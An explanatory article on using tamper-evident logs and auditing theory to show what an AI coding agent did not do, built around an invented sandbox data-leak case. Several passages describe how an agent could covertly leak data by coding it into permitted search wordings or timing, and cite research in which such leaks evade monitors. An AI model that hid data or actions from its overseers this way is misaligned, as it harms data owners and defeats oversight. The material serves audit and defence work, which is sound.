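# Proving what an AI agent did not do with tamper-evident action logs

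## What does a log of an AI agent's actions contain, and who writes it?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to predict text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, process files and send messages, often for hours with nobody watching each step. The agent's log, a file of dated entries describing its actions, is then the main evidence of what it did. A log is tamper-evident if it is designed so that people can detect later changes to its entries.

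Most people open an AI agent's log to find something that happened, such as the step that broke a program, but after an incident they often need to know what the agent did not do. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the agent and normally holds its logs, makes a negative claim that the agent did not do a particular thing in a given period. For example, it may claim that no customer data left the company or that the agent never used a certain password. An auditor is anyone outside the operator who must judge the claim from the records, such as a regulator, a court, an investigator or a person whose data leaked. The auditor was not present and can work only with what software recorded, so they first need to know which actions leave an entry and who writes it.

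### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how tool calls let it act. In a tool call, the model outputs text in a prescribed format that names a tool, such as "run a shell command", and gives its arguments. A separate program performs the action and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. Repeating this process lets the model take the result of each step into account when it produces the next.

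The program that runs this loop is the agent harness. It assembles the model's input, executes tool calls within the permissions the user has granted, and usually writes the log. The model normally runs on its provider's servers, while the harness runs elsewhere and connects to it over the internet. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes Anthropic's official documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

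A coding agent is an agent with tools for reading and writing files and running programs. Since it can write a program and then run it, a single tool call may set off any number of further actions, which makes a complete record difficult to keep. An auditor also can't question the agent afterwards as they might question an employee. Gunsilius and colleagues note that the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so any account it gives later can rest only on records that someone gives it.

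### The disputed run

An invented case, the disputed run, illustrates these terms. A company runs a coding agent for 40 hours in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. The sandbox contains a customer table that compresses to 50 MB. The agent makes 2,000 tool calls, and 300 requests leave the sandbox, not counting the harness's traffic with the model's provider. The network rules allow requests only to a package mirror, which is a server holding copies of public software libraries, and a search service. Some time later, the customer table appears for sale. The operator reviews its records and announces that "no exfiltration occurred", where exfiltration means the movement of protected data to a place where it must not go.

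The operator may be right, and the table may have leaked through an employee or an old backup, but it is hard for anyone to tell.

Coding agents commonly run with restricted internet access. GitHub, the code-hosting company, puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall with a list of permitted hosts, and gives the risk of data exfiltration as a reason. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes internet access as off by default for cloud tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. Users can allow access to the domains they need, and OpenAI advises them to review the agent's work log, though this review is only as reliable as the log.

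### One action, from the model's reply to the receiving server

In one of the 2,000 tool calls, the agent needs a software library, and the model's reply contains the shell tool's name and a command to install the library from the package mirror.

The model's reply is generated on the provider's server, and the provider can store it along with the request that prompted it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved such copies from one provider after their experiments for *Hearsay*, a study of the records that harnesses leave behind. They point out that an operator cannot change these copies. A provider's copy is good evidence that the model emitted a certain command, but it does not show whether the command ran or what it did.

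Next the harness reads the reply, checks permissions, starts the command and writes its own entry. Claude Code keeps a transcript, which *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) defines as conversation and tool activity stored locally in plain text, so anyone with write access to its folder can change it with a text editor. A company that wants a central copy of events has to switch on an export. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the export includes an event for each completed tool call, with the tool's name, an identifier, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of the input and result in bytes. By default, the event omits the command itself. A setting adds the arguments, but the harness then cuts individual values at 512 characters and the whole set at about 4,000. With the default settings, our installation would appear as a successful shell call that had a small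 input and took a few seconds, and an auditor could not tell it from any other short command. The harness also records the provider's identifier for each model request when the provider returns one, so someone can match the harness's entries with the provider's copies.

The operating system is the layer below the harness. The shell command starts a package manager, which opens files, connects to the mirror and perhaps runs an installation script that starts programs of its own. All of these actions go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, where monitoring software can record the processes, files and connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an application-level monitor, which shows a successful "execute script" call, with a system-level monitor, which shows a shell process writing to a file. An application-level monitor can miss a shell command entirely,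 because it covers only what the agent's framework reports. Claude Code's own export has a smaller version of this limit, since Claude Code does not pass the export settings on to the programs that its shell tool starts.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentLoupe* that system-level tools, including those that record from the kernel, capture an agent's actions but not the conversation needed to interpret them. They also note that a file the agent writes can lead an unrelated program to act hours later, after the agent has exited. A monitor that follows only the agent's own processes will miss the connection. Keeping such records adds little overhead. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9 per cent over three coding tasks. Bao and colleagues measured at most 8 per cent with a tool that also labels files and connections with the model exchange that led to them.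 Both figures come from a handful of runs on a single machine.

The installation request has to pass through the network exit to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes routing this traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that enforces the list of permitted domains. OpenAI's destination rules for Codex also cover scripts and subprocesses that a command starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A log at this exit could therefore include requests from an installation script that the harness does not record. It could hold the time, the destination and the number of bytes sent, but not necessarily the content. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its sandbox that the filter restricts domains and does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

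Finally, the package mirror receives the request and may log the package fetched, the time, and the requester's address. If an outside company runs the mirror, the operator can't alter that entry. If the operator runs it, the auditor must still trust the operator, even if a different department keeps the log.

An agent's actions in one installation can therefore leave traces in five places, called capture points. A trace outside the harness is an independent record if neither the agent nor its harness controls the software that writes it. The operator may still control that software, as it usually does with the operating system and the proxy. To support a denial that the agent did something, the operator needs a record that is independent of the operator as well.

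In practice, the auditor may get only the harness's own account of what the agent did. Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept a log that new entries can only extend, but the software running the agent wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgements, quoting file and line for each. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. No human annotator rechecked this property, so the exact count deserves a little caution.

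### Hashes, signatures and chains

Software vendors often answer worries about logs with cryptography, and three tools come up constantly.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits (32 bytes). The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a fingerprint. Someone who has kept a file's 32-byte fingerprint can check years later whether the file has changed, even if it is many gigabytes long.

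To sign data digitally, the signer computes a signature from the data and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes describe anything real or that the same person did not also sign a different version.

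A hash chain joins log entries so that each contains the fingerprint of the one before. Suppose that three entries from the disputed run record an installation (e1), a test of the new code (e2) and a query to the search service (e3). Writing H for the hash function and a vertical bar for putting two pieces of data together, the harness computes:

h1 = H(e1)

h2 = H(h1 | e2)

h3 = H(h2 | e3)

It stores each fingerprint beside its entry and signs it. To verify the log, an auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the top and tests the signatures. Here is what happens if an intruder who lacks the signing key interferes with the file:

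| Change to the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone rewords e2 | The recomputed h2 differs from the stored one. Replacing h2 and h3 as well leaves signatures that no longer fit |
| Someone removes e2 | h3 covers h2, but the entry before e3 is now e1, with fingerprint h1 |
| Someone inserts an entry between e1 and e2 | h2 covers h1 and not the fingerprint of the new entry |
| Someone swaps e2 and e3 | Both fingerprints fail |
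| Someone removes e3 | No break: e1 and e2 form a valid, shorter chain |

The last row is easy to overlook. A chain protects the order and wording of the entries before a given one, but by itself it doesn't reveal whether later entries have been removed.

A keeper who holds every key can alter the log much more easily than the intruder can. The keeper rewords e2, computes a new h2 and from it a new h3, and signs both. The new chain passes every test because it is correctly built. For 2,000 entries, the work would take an ordinary laptop about a second. Only someone who had kept the old h3 could detect the change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a teaching example in which an email agent's signed and chained log verifies, but without a checkpoint (a short signed summary of the log that an independent party holds), verification cannot rule out that someone rebuilt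 the chain. Stronger log designs address this weakness by making the keeper commit to the log's contents in front of others.

In the disputed run, the operator holds the log and usually the keys. A plain hash chain would then protect the log against a thief or a careless administrator, but not against the operator, who issues the denial.

### Integrity and completeness

Even if the keys are safe and the chain is the original one, hashing cannot show that a log is complete, only that it has integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if every event of a stated kind in a stated period has an entry.

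Suppose entry 1,204 of the disputed run recorded 3 MB going out to the package mirror, and an employee without the signing key later changed the figure to 3 kB. That is a failure of integrity, and the chain exposes it. Now suppose an installation script opened its own connection, but the harness recorded only that the shell command had succeeded. All 2,000 entries are accurate and pass verification, and their signatures are valid, but none of them records the connection. The chain doesn't reveal the omission because it links each entry only to the one before it, whether or not other events happened in between.

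Numbering the entries does not help much either, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes. Gaps in the numbers can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic says Claude Code restarts its event counter with each new process, so in a resumed session a later event may have the same number as an earlier one, or a lower one.

Zhao and colleagues take this distinction from an international auditing standard, which separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books record every event). They note that auditors test completeness by checking that events in independent sources also appear in the books. In the email example, the mail gateway's log shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's verified log shows only three. Comparing the logs does not explain the difference. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route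 its log does not cover, an entry may have been lost from the log, or a person may have been using the account. Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching, but Dai and colleagues found the same defect in real logs from a widely used harness, which left out tool calls the model had made.

To support the statement that "no exfiltration occurred", the operator therefore needs a record that nobody has changed since it was written and that leaves out nothing relevant.

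## Which claims that something did not happen can a record settle at all?

Suppose the operator of the disputed run does hold such a record. Every tool call, every file that a program in the sandbox opened and every request that left the sandbox has an accurate entry, and nobody has changed the entries since. Real logs fall well short of this, but the assumption is useful because some denials remain unproven even with a perfect log. Here are five things the operator might say, in rough order of difficulty:

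1. The agent never called the email tool.
2. The agent sent nothing to a particular file-sharing site.
3. No bytes left the sandbox except to the package mirror and the search service.
4. No protected information left by any route.
5. The agent never tried to leak the table, or never meant to.

An auditor can check the claims about the tool, the site and the destinations by reading the record from start to finish. The claim about protected information is closest to what the operator announced, but reading the record usually won't settle it.

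### Claims that a single entry can refute

The claim about the email tool is false if any entry shows a call to that tool and true if none does, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret what the agent was doing. Computer scientists call such a claim a safety property, a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens during a run. The term has little to do with safety in the everyday sense. Alpern and Schneider, who worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, set two conditions for the bad thing. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates them: an observer can detect the bad thing after a finite time, and no later event can make up for it. A request to the file-sharing site meets both conditions because it happens at a definite moment and the agent can't unsend it.

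In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it when it is about to break one. He showed that only safety properties qualify, because the monitor can observe only the current run, up to the present moment. One of his examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop it before it sends a message. An auditor can apply the same test to a finished log, entry by entry. The auditor also knows how the run ended, but still cannot observe other runs the program might have had.

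Some promises about a program can't be proved broken by any log. For example, if the operator promises that the agent will eventually delete its working copy of the table, the agent might still do so after the log ends, however long the log is. Setting a deadline solves this problem, as Schneider points out for promises that a service will be available.

The three checkable claims require different amounts of the record. For the claim about the email tool, the auditor needs only the harness's list of tool calls, though the result may not mean much because a shell command can also send email. For the claim about the file-sharing site, the auditor needs every connection that any process opened, including those opened by installation scripts. The claim about permitted destinations requires the same connections and an accurate list of what the rules allowed. The auditor needs the whole record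 to support any of these claims, but can refute one with a single genuine entry.

### Why lost information is harder to rule out

Suppose the record shows that all 300 requests went to the package mirror or the search service. Then the claim about destinations is true. But the contents of those requests may have depended on the customer table. The claim that no information about the table left the sandbox means that an outsider would have seen the same requests whatever the table contained. This is a comparison between the actual run and hypothetical runs in which the sandbox held different tables.

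*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave this idea its classic form, noninterference. SRI, the research institute that developed the theory, explains that one security domain does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other later sees. Clarkson and Schneider restate the original test in terms of users: deleting all commands by high-clearance users from any run must leave what low-clearance users see exactly the same. In the disputed run, the table corresponds to the high-clearance users and the outside servers correspond to the low-clearance users.

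Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property can be judged one run at a time, but a hyperproperty applies to the set of all runs a system could produce. They give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. This program satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets, because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second program that always outputs the secret bit breaks the rule. If the secret is 1, a run of either program can leave the same record, a single 1.

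An auditor can run the agent again with a different table, and the pair of runs can refute some rules about information flow. One such rule, observational determinism, requires that any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start continue to look alike. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent would fail this test even if it never opened the table. Looser rules allow for randomness and require only that what outsiders see be compatible with many different secrets. Clarkson and Schneider's results imply that no finite set of runs can establish a violation of these looser rules. Reruns can still give useful statistical evidence, but not the yes or no answer that the email claim allows.

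### Two runs with the same log

Suppose the agent makes eight searches about ordinary programming questions, each of which has two equally natural wordings. In run A, the model's random sampling determines each wording. In run B, the agent uses a code in which one wording stands for 0 and the other for 1, and the eight searches encode one byte of the customer table. If the random choices in run A happen to match the wordings in run B, the two logs are identical, and so are their hashes. Yet only run B disclosed customer data, which anyone at the search service who knew the code could read.

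Even a long series of coded messages need not show a pattern. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example. An agent reads a report of a technical incident and sends a message that names one of 16 routes for handling it, plus one extra bit. An honest agent sets the extra bit by flipping a fair coin, while a leaking agent copies it from a private field that is 0 or 1 equally often. Both agents name the right route every time, and their messages have exactly the same statistical distribution, but the honest message carries 4 bits of information about the report and the leaking one carries 5. An auditor who has every message, knows the correct route for each incident and knows exactly how an honest agent behaves still can't tell the two apart.

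The auditor lacks a trusted record that pairs each message with the private data behind it. An auditor who saw one message and its private bit could identify the right agent 75% of the time, compared with 50% from the message alone, and more messages would improve the odds. For the disputed run, the auditor therefore needs the customer table as well as the log. The two records are still not enough if the agent and the receiver share a secret key, because the coded messages can then look random even when compared with the table.

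Pandey and colleagues also tested the idea with a small open-weight language model on an artificial routing task. A reader who knew the code recovered the private bit from all 8,192 test messages, while 98.6 per cent of incidents were still routed correctly, compared with 98.9 per cent with an honest sender. General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the method ranked a leaking message above an honest one 64.5 per cent of the time, rising to 97.2 per cent when it compared groups of sixteen. Against another sender, whose messages were statistically closer to honest ones, the same monitor's rate on single messages was only 54 per cent. These results are evidence that such leaks are feasible and hard to see, but not that ordinary agents produce them, because the experimenters controlled the sender's software.

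### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong outputs would show the customer that the program works badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

Lampson's list of possible leaks includes obvious ones, such as a file or a message, and less obvious ones, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and whose figures could encode data. The program could also send a signal by varying its load on the machine, which another program could detect by timing its own progress. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, one not meant for passing information at all. People now often use the term more broadly, to include the choice among permitted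 requests, as in run B. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

That leaves the operator with two ways to make a provable claim. One is to make a stricter claim that is a safety property. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow do this by enforcing a stricter rule that implies no information flowed. If no program in the sandbox ever opened the customer table or a copy of it, then no information from the table left through the agent. A complete record of file accesses can show that no program did. A rule against sending anything after opening the table would also work, at least for the routes it covers. But an agent that used the table for its job and then installed packages would break both rules even if it leaked nothing.

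The other way is to accept that some information may have left and ask how much. Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative to closing them. He thought that suitably restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

### An upper bound on what left

A message that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits, because its reader can use it to tell apart at most N cases. A one-byte character has 256 possible values and so carries at most 8 bits. Suppose that each of the 300 requests in the disputed run contained at most 2,000 characters that the agent was free to choose. Then the request text could have carried at most:

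300 requests × 2,000 characters × 1 byte = 600,000 bytes, or 600 kB

This calculation treats every free character as if the agent had chosen it to carry stolen data. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a design for agent software from Amazon, justifies counting every byte of a request because an agent can hide a secret in any of them. The bound therefore holds for any encoding or encryption, including ones nobody has thought of. A similar limit applies when a message is hidden in a language model's random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) shows that such a message can carry no more information than the entropy of the model's output, a measure in bits of how unpredictable that output is.

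The customer table compresses to 50 MB, about 83 times the bound, so the whole table did not leave in the text of these requests. If the seller is offering the complete table, this is a strong point for the operator, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. If the seller has shown only a few thousand rows, the bound hardly helps. It is also little help with small secrets such as 256-bit cryptographic keys, which take up 32 bytes each, because a single request had room for 62 of them.

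The comparison assumes that the file cannot be compressed far below 50 MB and that the receiver had none of its contents already. The 50 MB figure comes from one compression program. Another might do better, but it would have to make the file a further 83 times smaller to fit in 600 kB. The second assumption is the more serious worry, because someone with last month's backup needs only the changes since then, which might easily fit in 600 kB. Eisenach and colleagues make the general point that a receiver gains from a message only what it could not have reconstructed for itself.

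The operator can lower the bound by showing that the agent had fewer choices in what it could send. Suppose 240 of the requests went to the package mirror, and the proxy accepted only a fixed form naming one of 500,000 packages. Each request then carries at most log₂ 500,000, or about 19 bits, and all 240 together carry less than 600 bytes. The remaining 60 free-text searches could still carry 120 kB, so they account for nearly all of the bound. Pandey and colleagues got a similar effect by replacing each message with a standard form of the route it named. The receiver made exactly the same decisions as before, and each message retained at most 0.028 bits about the private field.

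### Why scanning is weaker than counting

Companies more often look for leaks by scanning outgoing traffic for known sensitive strings, such as card numbers or passages from catalogued documents. Borders and Prakash explained in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008) that these scanners catch accidental and plain-text leaks but can't recognise the same data once it is encrypted or disguised. In run B, a scanner would find eight ordinary programming questions. A clean scan therefore supports the claim that the table did not leave in a recognisable form, which is much less than the operator announced.

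Borders and Prakash proposed measuring the most information that could have left a computer. A plain byte count sets this limit very high because normal traffic is bulky. One computer browsing a social network for half an hour sent over 1.3 MB of request data, enough to hold about 195,000 card numbers. Borders and Prakash reduced the count by leaving out whatever an outsider could have predicted, such as headers that repeat from one request to the next. When a user followed one of n links on a page, they counted log₂ n bits instead of the full address. These changes cut the total for the social networking session to 15 kB and reduced a session of blog reading from 109 kB to 351 bytes.

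Scanning can find an actual leak, and customer rows in a request would prove that one occurred. Counting only gives a capacity bound, which limits how large an undetected leak could have been. An investigator with access to the request text has good reason to do both.

### What the bound leaves out

The 600 kB figure covers only request text. The choice between two destinations adds one bit per request, or 38 bytes over the run. If the agent could also set headers or other fields outside the 2,000 characters, the auditor has to add those.

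Timing is harder to deal with, and Borders and Prakash did not quantify it, but a rough calculation is possible for the disputed run. If the recipient can tell to the second when each request arrives, and no two arrive in the same second, there are about 2³⁰⁹⁹ ways to place 300 requests among the 144,000 seconds in forty hours. The timing could therefore carry about 3,100 bits, or a little under 400 bytes. With a clock accurate to a millisecond, the figure is about 760 bytes. That is far too little to leak a 50 MB table, but even the one-second timing could carry twelve keys. Counting what was sent therefore does little to show that a key did not leak.

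A larger gap is that data could leave by a route the count omits. The 300 requests exclude the harness's traffic with the model's provider, so if the agent read rows of the table into its conversation, those rows went to the provider's servers without being counted. That was a transfer, though not exfiltration if the operator's contract allows it. The code that the agent delivered at the end also left the sandbox and could contain data. If a process found a way out that the proxy did not record, the bound does not cover it, and the calculation does not estimate how likely that is.

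Counting what the agent read avoids part of this problem, because information that never reached the agent can't leave through it. Eisenach and colleagues propose keeping two running totals for each kind of protected information: the bytes that entered the agent's state and the bytes it sent while holding them. The leak can't exceed the smaller total. In their example, an agent that holds 64 protected bytes and sends two requests of 50 bytes has leaked at most 64 bytes, however it arranged them. If the file records of the disputed run show that programs in the sandbox read only 200 kB of the customer table, at most 200 kB of the table left by any route, including timing and connections that nobody recorded.

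Amazon's researchers have designed this part of *L3M* but not yet built it, and it works only if the meter counts every read. To avoid missing any, the design counts all unclassified input from outside as protected, which is a sensible habit for an auditor too. But if the agent loaded the entire table to do its work, the reading total is the size of the table, and only the count of what it sent out is useful.

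### Attempts and intent

Whether a record can show that the agent never tried to leak the table depends on what counts as trying. Schneider treats access control as a safety property that rules out any run ending with an attempt at a forbidden operation. An attempt in this narrow sense is an event that can be logged. An auditor can check whether the agent ever requested a forbidden destination, but only if the proxy logs the requests it refuses. Steps before a request are harder to judge. The agent may have written a script to copy the table, then deleted the script without running it. The file record would show that a script had existed but perhaps not what it was for.

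Intent is even harder to establish, because different causes can produce the same entries, as in runs A and B. A plan to copy the table, written in the model's reasoning or in a comment in its code, would be good evidence of an attempt. The absence of such text is much weaker evidence against an attempt, since a model can act without first writing down why.

Zhao and colleagues say that even a complete set of records cannot establish intent or what a person understood when approving an action. They say the same of rules that depend on meaning, such as a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information". For example, if one of the agent's searches quoted an error message that contained a customer's unusual surname, the log would contain the full query, but two careful auditors could still disagree about whether it identified anyone.

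## When does an empty log count as evidence of absence?

Most operators log some of an agent's actions but not every file access and request. After an incident, they search the log and report that they found no sign of a leak. Here, an empty log means one with no entries of the kind being searched for, even if it has thousands of others. Whether an empty log supports the operator's denial depends on what it would have contained if there had been a leak.

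### Fixing the claim before reading the log

Zhao and colleagues start with the claim itself. They call a claim about an agent auditable when its maker has specified four things:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to have followed, including the version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
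- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

All four have to be settled before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise an operator could read the records and then narrow its claim to fit them.

"No exfiltration occurred" specifies none of the four. An auditable version for the disputed run might be that every connection that a program in the sandbox opened during the 40 hours went to the package mirror or the search service, as the network rules then in force required. The record would be a connection log with a named writer, and one connection to anywhere else would refute the claim. This claim is narrower than the announcement because it covers where the connections went, but not what information they carried.

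The auditor can return one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that a genuine action within the claim's scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action within that scope, and each of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Two histories that leave the same log

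Zhao and colleagues prove that some records can never justify a verdict of "supported". In their model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may omit actions but never records one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. A world is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

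The harness's log of the disputed run would be identical in two different cases. In the first, programs in the sandbox made only the 300 known requests. In the second, they made the same requests, but an installation script also opened an unrecorded connection to a file-sharing site. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the script opened the connection, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the rule is sound only if it returns "undecidable".

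The argument applies to any claim that an agent did not take a forbidden action. If the agent could have taken the action without changing any independent record, the auditor could have the same evidence whether the claim is true or false. This is always the case when the auditor has only the audited party's own records.

Cryptography doesn't help here, because the signatures, the hash chain and any outside party's checkpoint of the operator's entries are the same whether the action never happened or the operator left it out of the log. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of these tools, applied to the entries the audited party submits, can justify a verdict of "supported".

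A log can also record the relevant action without enough detail to settle the question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers a log that shows when each action occurred and whether the rules permitted it. Such a log may show that the agent sent something, but not whether the content was protected or the channel led outside the company. To show whether protected data left the company, the log must label both the data and the boundary. Janssen adds that even a log with these labels may be incomplete or falsely labelled.

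### What happens if the assumptions fail

A sound rule must be right in every world consistent with the model's assumptions. Dropping an assumption allows more worlds, so it can make a firm verdict undecidable but never the reverse.

If the operator can invent entries, the proof that its own log can't support its denial still holds, but the denial becomes harder to contradict. An entry in the harness's log that shows a forbidden connection would no longer prove that the agent made one. An auditor can usually treat such an entry as an admission, because operators seldom invent evidence against themselves. But an operator might do so to blame the agent for a leak when an employee was responsible.

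The assumption about independent writers matters more in practice. Zhao and colleagues count a gateway run by the firm's IT department as independent of the team that runs the agent, which is reasonable for an internal audit. But a customer whose data leaked may distrust the whole company, and for that customer neither the gateway's log nor the operator's own records can support the denial. The same is true of the proxy's log in the disputed run if the operator controls the proxy. The assumption also fails if the proxy drops entries under heavy load, because a forbidden connection might be among them.

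An empty log supports the claim that an agent did not act only if there are also independent records, and even those may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues note that the claim would also require something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

### Refuting a denial is easier than supporting it

A log that shows no violations supports the claim that an agent committed none only if the log would have shown any violation that occurred. A single authenticated record of a violation disproves that claim, even if most of the other records are lost.

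The difference is smaller when the violation is itself an absence, as in the email case that Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate their method. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version covers emails with attachments sent to external addresses in March 2026. Each must fall within a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approved before sending and that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. An authorization server logs the grants, the mail gateway logs deliveries, and the agent keeps its own log. The case takes the auditor through five states of evidence:

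| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable | A configuration does not record what the agent sent |
| An email on which all three logs agree, with approval at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15 | This email meets the policy | Three separately written records match, though every other March email needs the same check |
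| An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat interface but no grant in a complete server log | The March claim is contradicted | The policy requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface isn't one |
| An email with no grant in any surviving record, after a storage migration lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable | The lost log may have contained a grant |
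| A fourth email in the gateway's log, where the agent's verified log has only three | This email is undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

The auditor can find no grant for either the press email or the email from the lost hour. The findings differ because the server's log was complete for the first email but not for the second. Even the finding of a contradiction is therefore inferred from the absence of a grant. Zhao and colleagues ran no agent and have not tested the method, so the case illustrates the reasoning but can't show how often auditors would get such questions right.

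### "Not listed" means "false" only in a complete list

Database researchers faced the same problem in the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database with no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, from which anyone would conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities. This conclusion relies on the closed-world assumption, under which a statement is false if nothing in the database proves it. Under the open-world assumption, the truth of such a statement is unknown.

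In another of Reiter's examples, a small database lists four teachers and the students they teach. Two of the teachers have no entry for student B. A query for the teachers who do not teach B returns those two under the closed-world assumption and nobody under the open-world assumption.

Databases use the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact not listed as false, because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones and listing them all may not be feasible. Similarly, a harness can record 2,000 tool calls but not everything the agent refrained from doing, so an operator who relies on an empty log is making the closed-world assumption. Reiter warns that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". A timetable or flight list normally meets this condition because its publisher intends it to be complete, but a harness's log doesn't meet it for network connections.

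The assumption can produce a contradiction. Reiter considers a database containing only the statement "A or B". Neither A nor B can be proved from it, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Similarly, either the agent or a person sent the fourth email. If neither log named the sender, treating both logs as complete would imply that nobody sent an email that the gateway delivered.

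### How much an empty log lowers the probability of a leak

A single far-fetched world is enough to rule out "supported", but people often have to act without certainty. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) treats the completeness of a search as a matter of degree. Someone looking for a sock can be fairly certain it is lost after checking only the drawer and the washing machine, and certain after searching the whole house.

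For a log, the degree of completeness is the capture probability c, the chance that the log would contain an entry revealing the leak if there had been one. Suppose that 10% of runs like the disputed run leak data, and that the log never shows a leak that did not happen. Out of 1,000 such runs, 100 leak and 900 do not. If c is 0.9, the logs reveal 90 of the leaks and miss 10. That makes 910 empty logs, 10 of which hide a leak, or 1.1%. In general:

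P(leak, given an empty log) = 0.1(1 − c) / (0.1(1 − c) + 0.9)

The table gives the result for this starting probability and two others.

| Probability of a leak before reading the log | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The starting probability matters a good deal in the disputed run because the customer table has turned up for sale. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the table leaked through the agent, an empty log lowers that to 1% only if the capture probability, c, is about 0.99. The strength of the log as evidence doesn't depend on the starting probability. An empty log is 1/(1 − c) times as probable without a leak as with one, which is 2 times for c = 0.5, 10 times for 0.9 and 100 times for 0.99.

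*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong. If a bear's visit makes tracks in the snow more likely, then looking for tracks and finding none lowers the probability that a bear came, though perhaps only slightly. An operator whose network logging was off learns nothing from an empty log, because c is then zero, just as a person who never checked the snow learns nothing from having seen no tracks.

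The opposite mistake is to treat an empty log as a sign of guilt. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a forum essay, describes how Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign. If sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence can't also be evidence of one. In the formula, the probability of a leak never rises above 10%, whatever the value of c. An auditor can reasonably call an empty log worthless, but not incriminating. However, if a proxy log has no entries for a run known to have made 300 requests, the recording failed.

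Vets routinely use this calculation to show that a region is free of a cattle disease. In a review of the methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that c corresponds to the surveillance programme's sensitivity, the chance that it would detect an infection if one were present. Vets usually assume there are no false alarms, because they investigate each positive test until they have confirmed or dismissed it. An auditor can justify the same assumption by investigating each suspicious entry.

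Vets also have to state the lowest level of infection that the programme is meant to detect. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, considered infection in 0.2% and 0.02% of herds separately. For an agent, the equivalent is the size of the leak. A capture probability means little without a stated size, because a log might be almost certain to reveal a 50 MB transfer but very unlikely to reveal a 32-byte key.

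### When the agent chooses an unrecorded route

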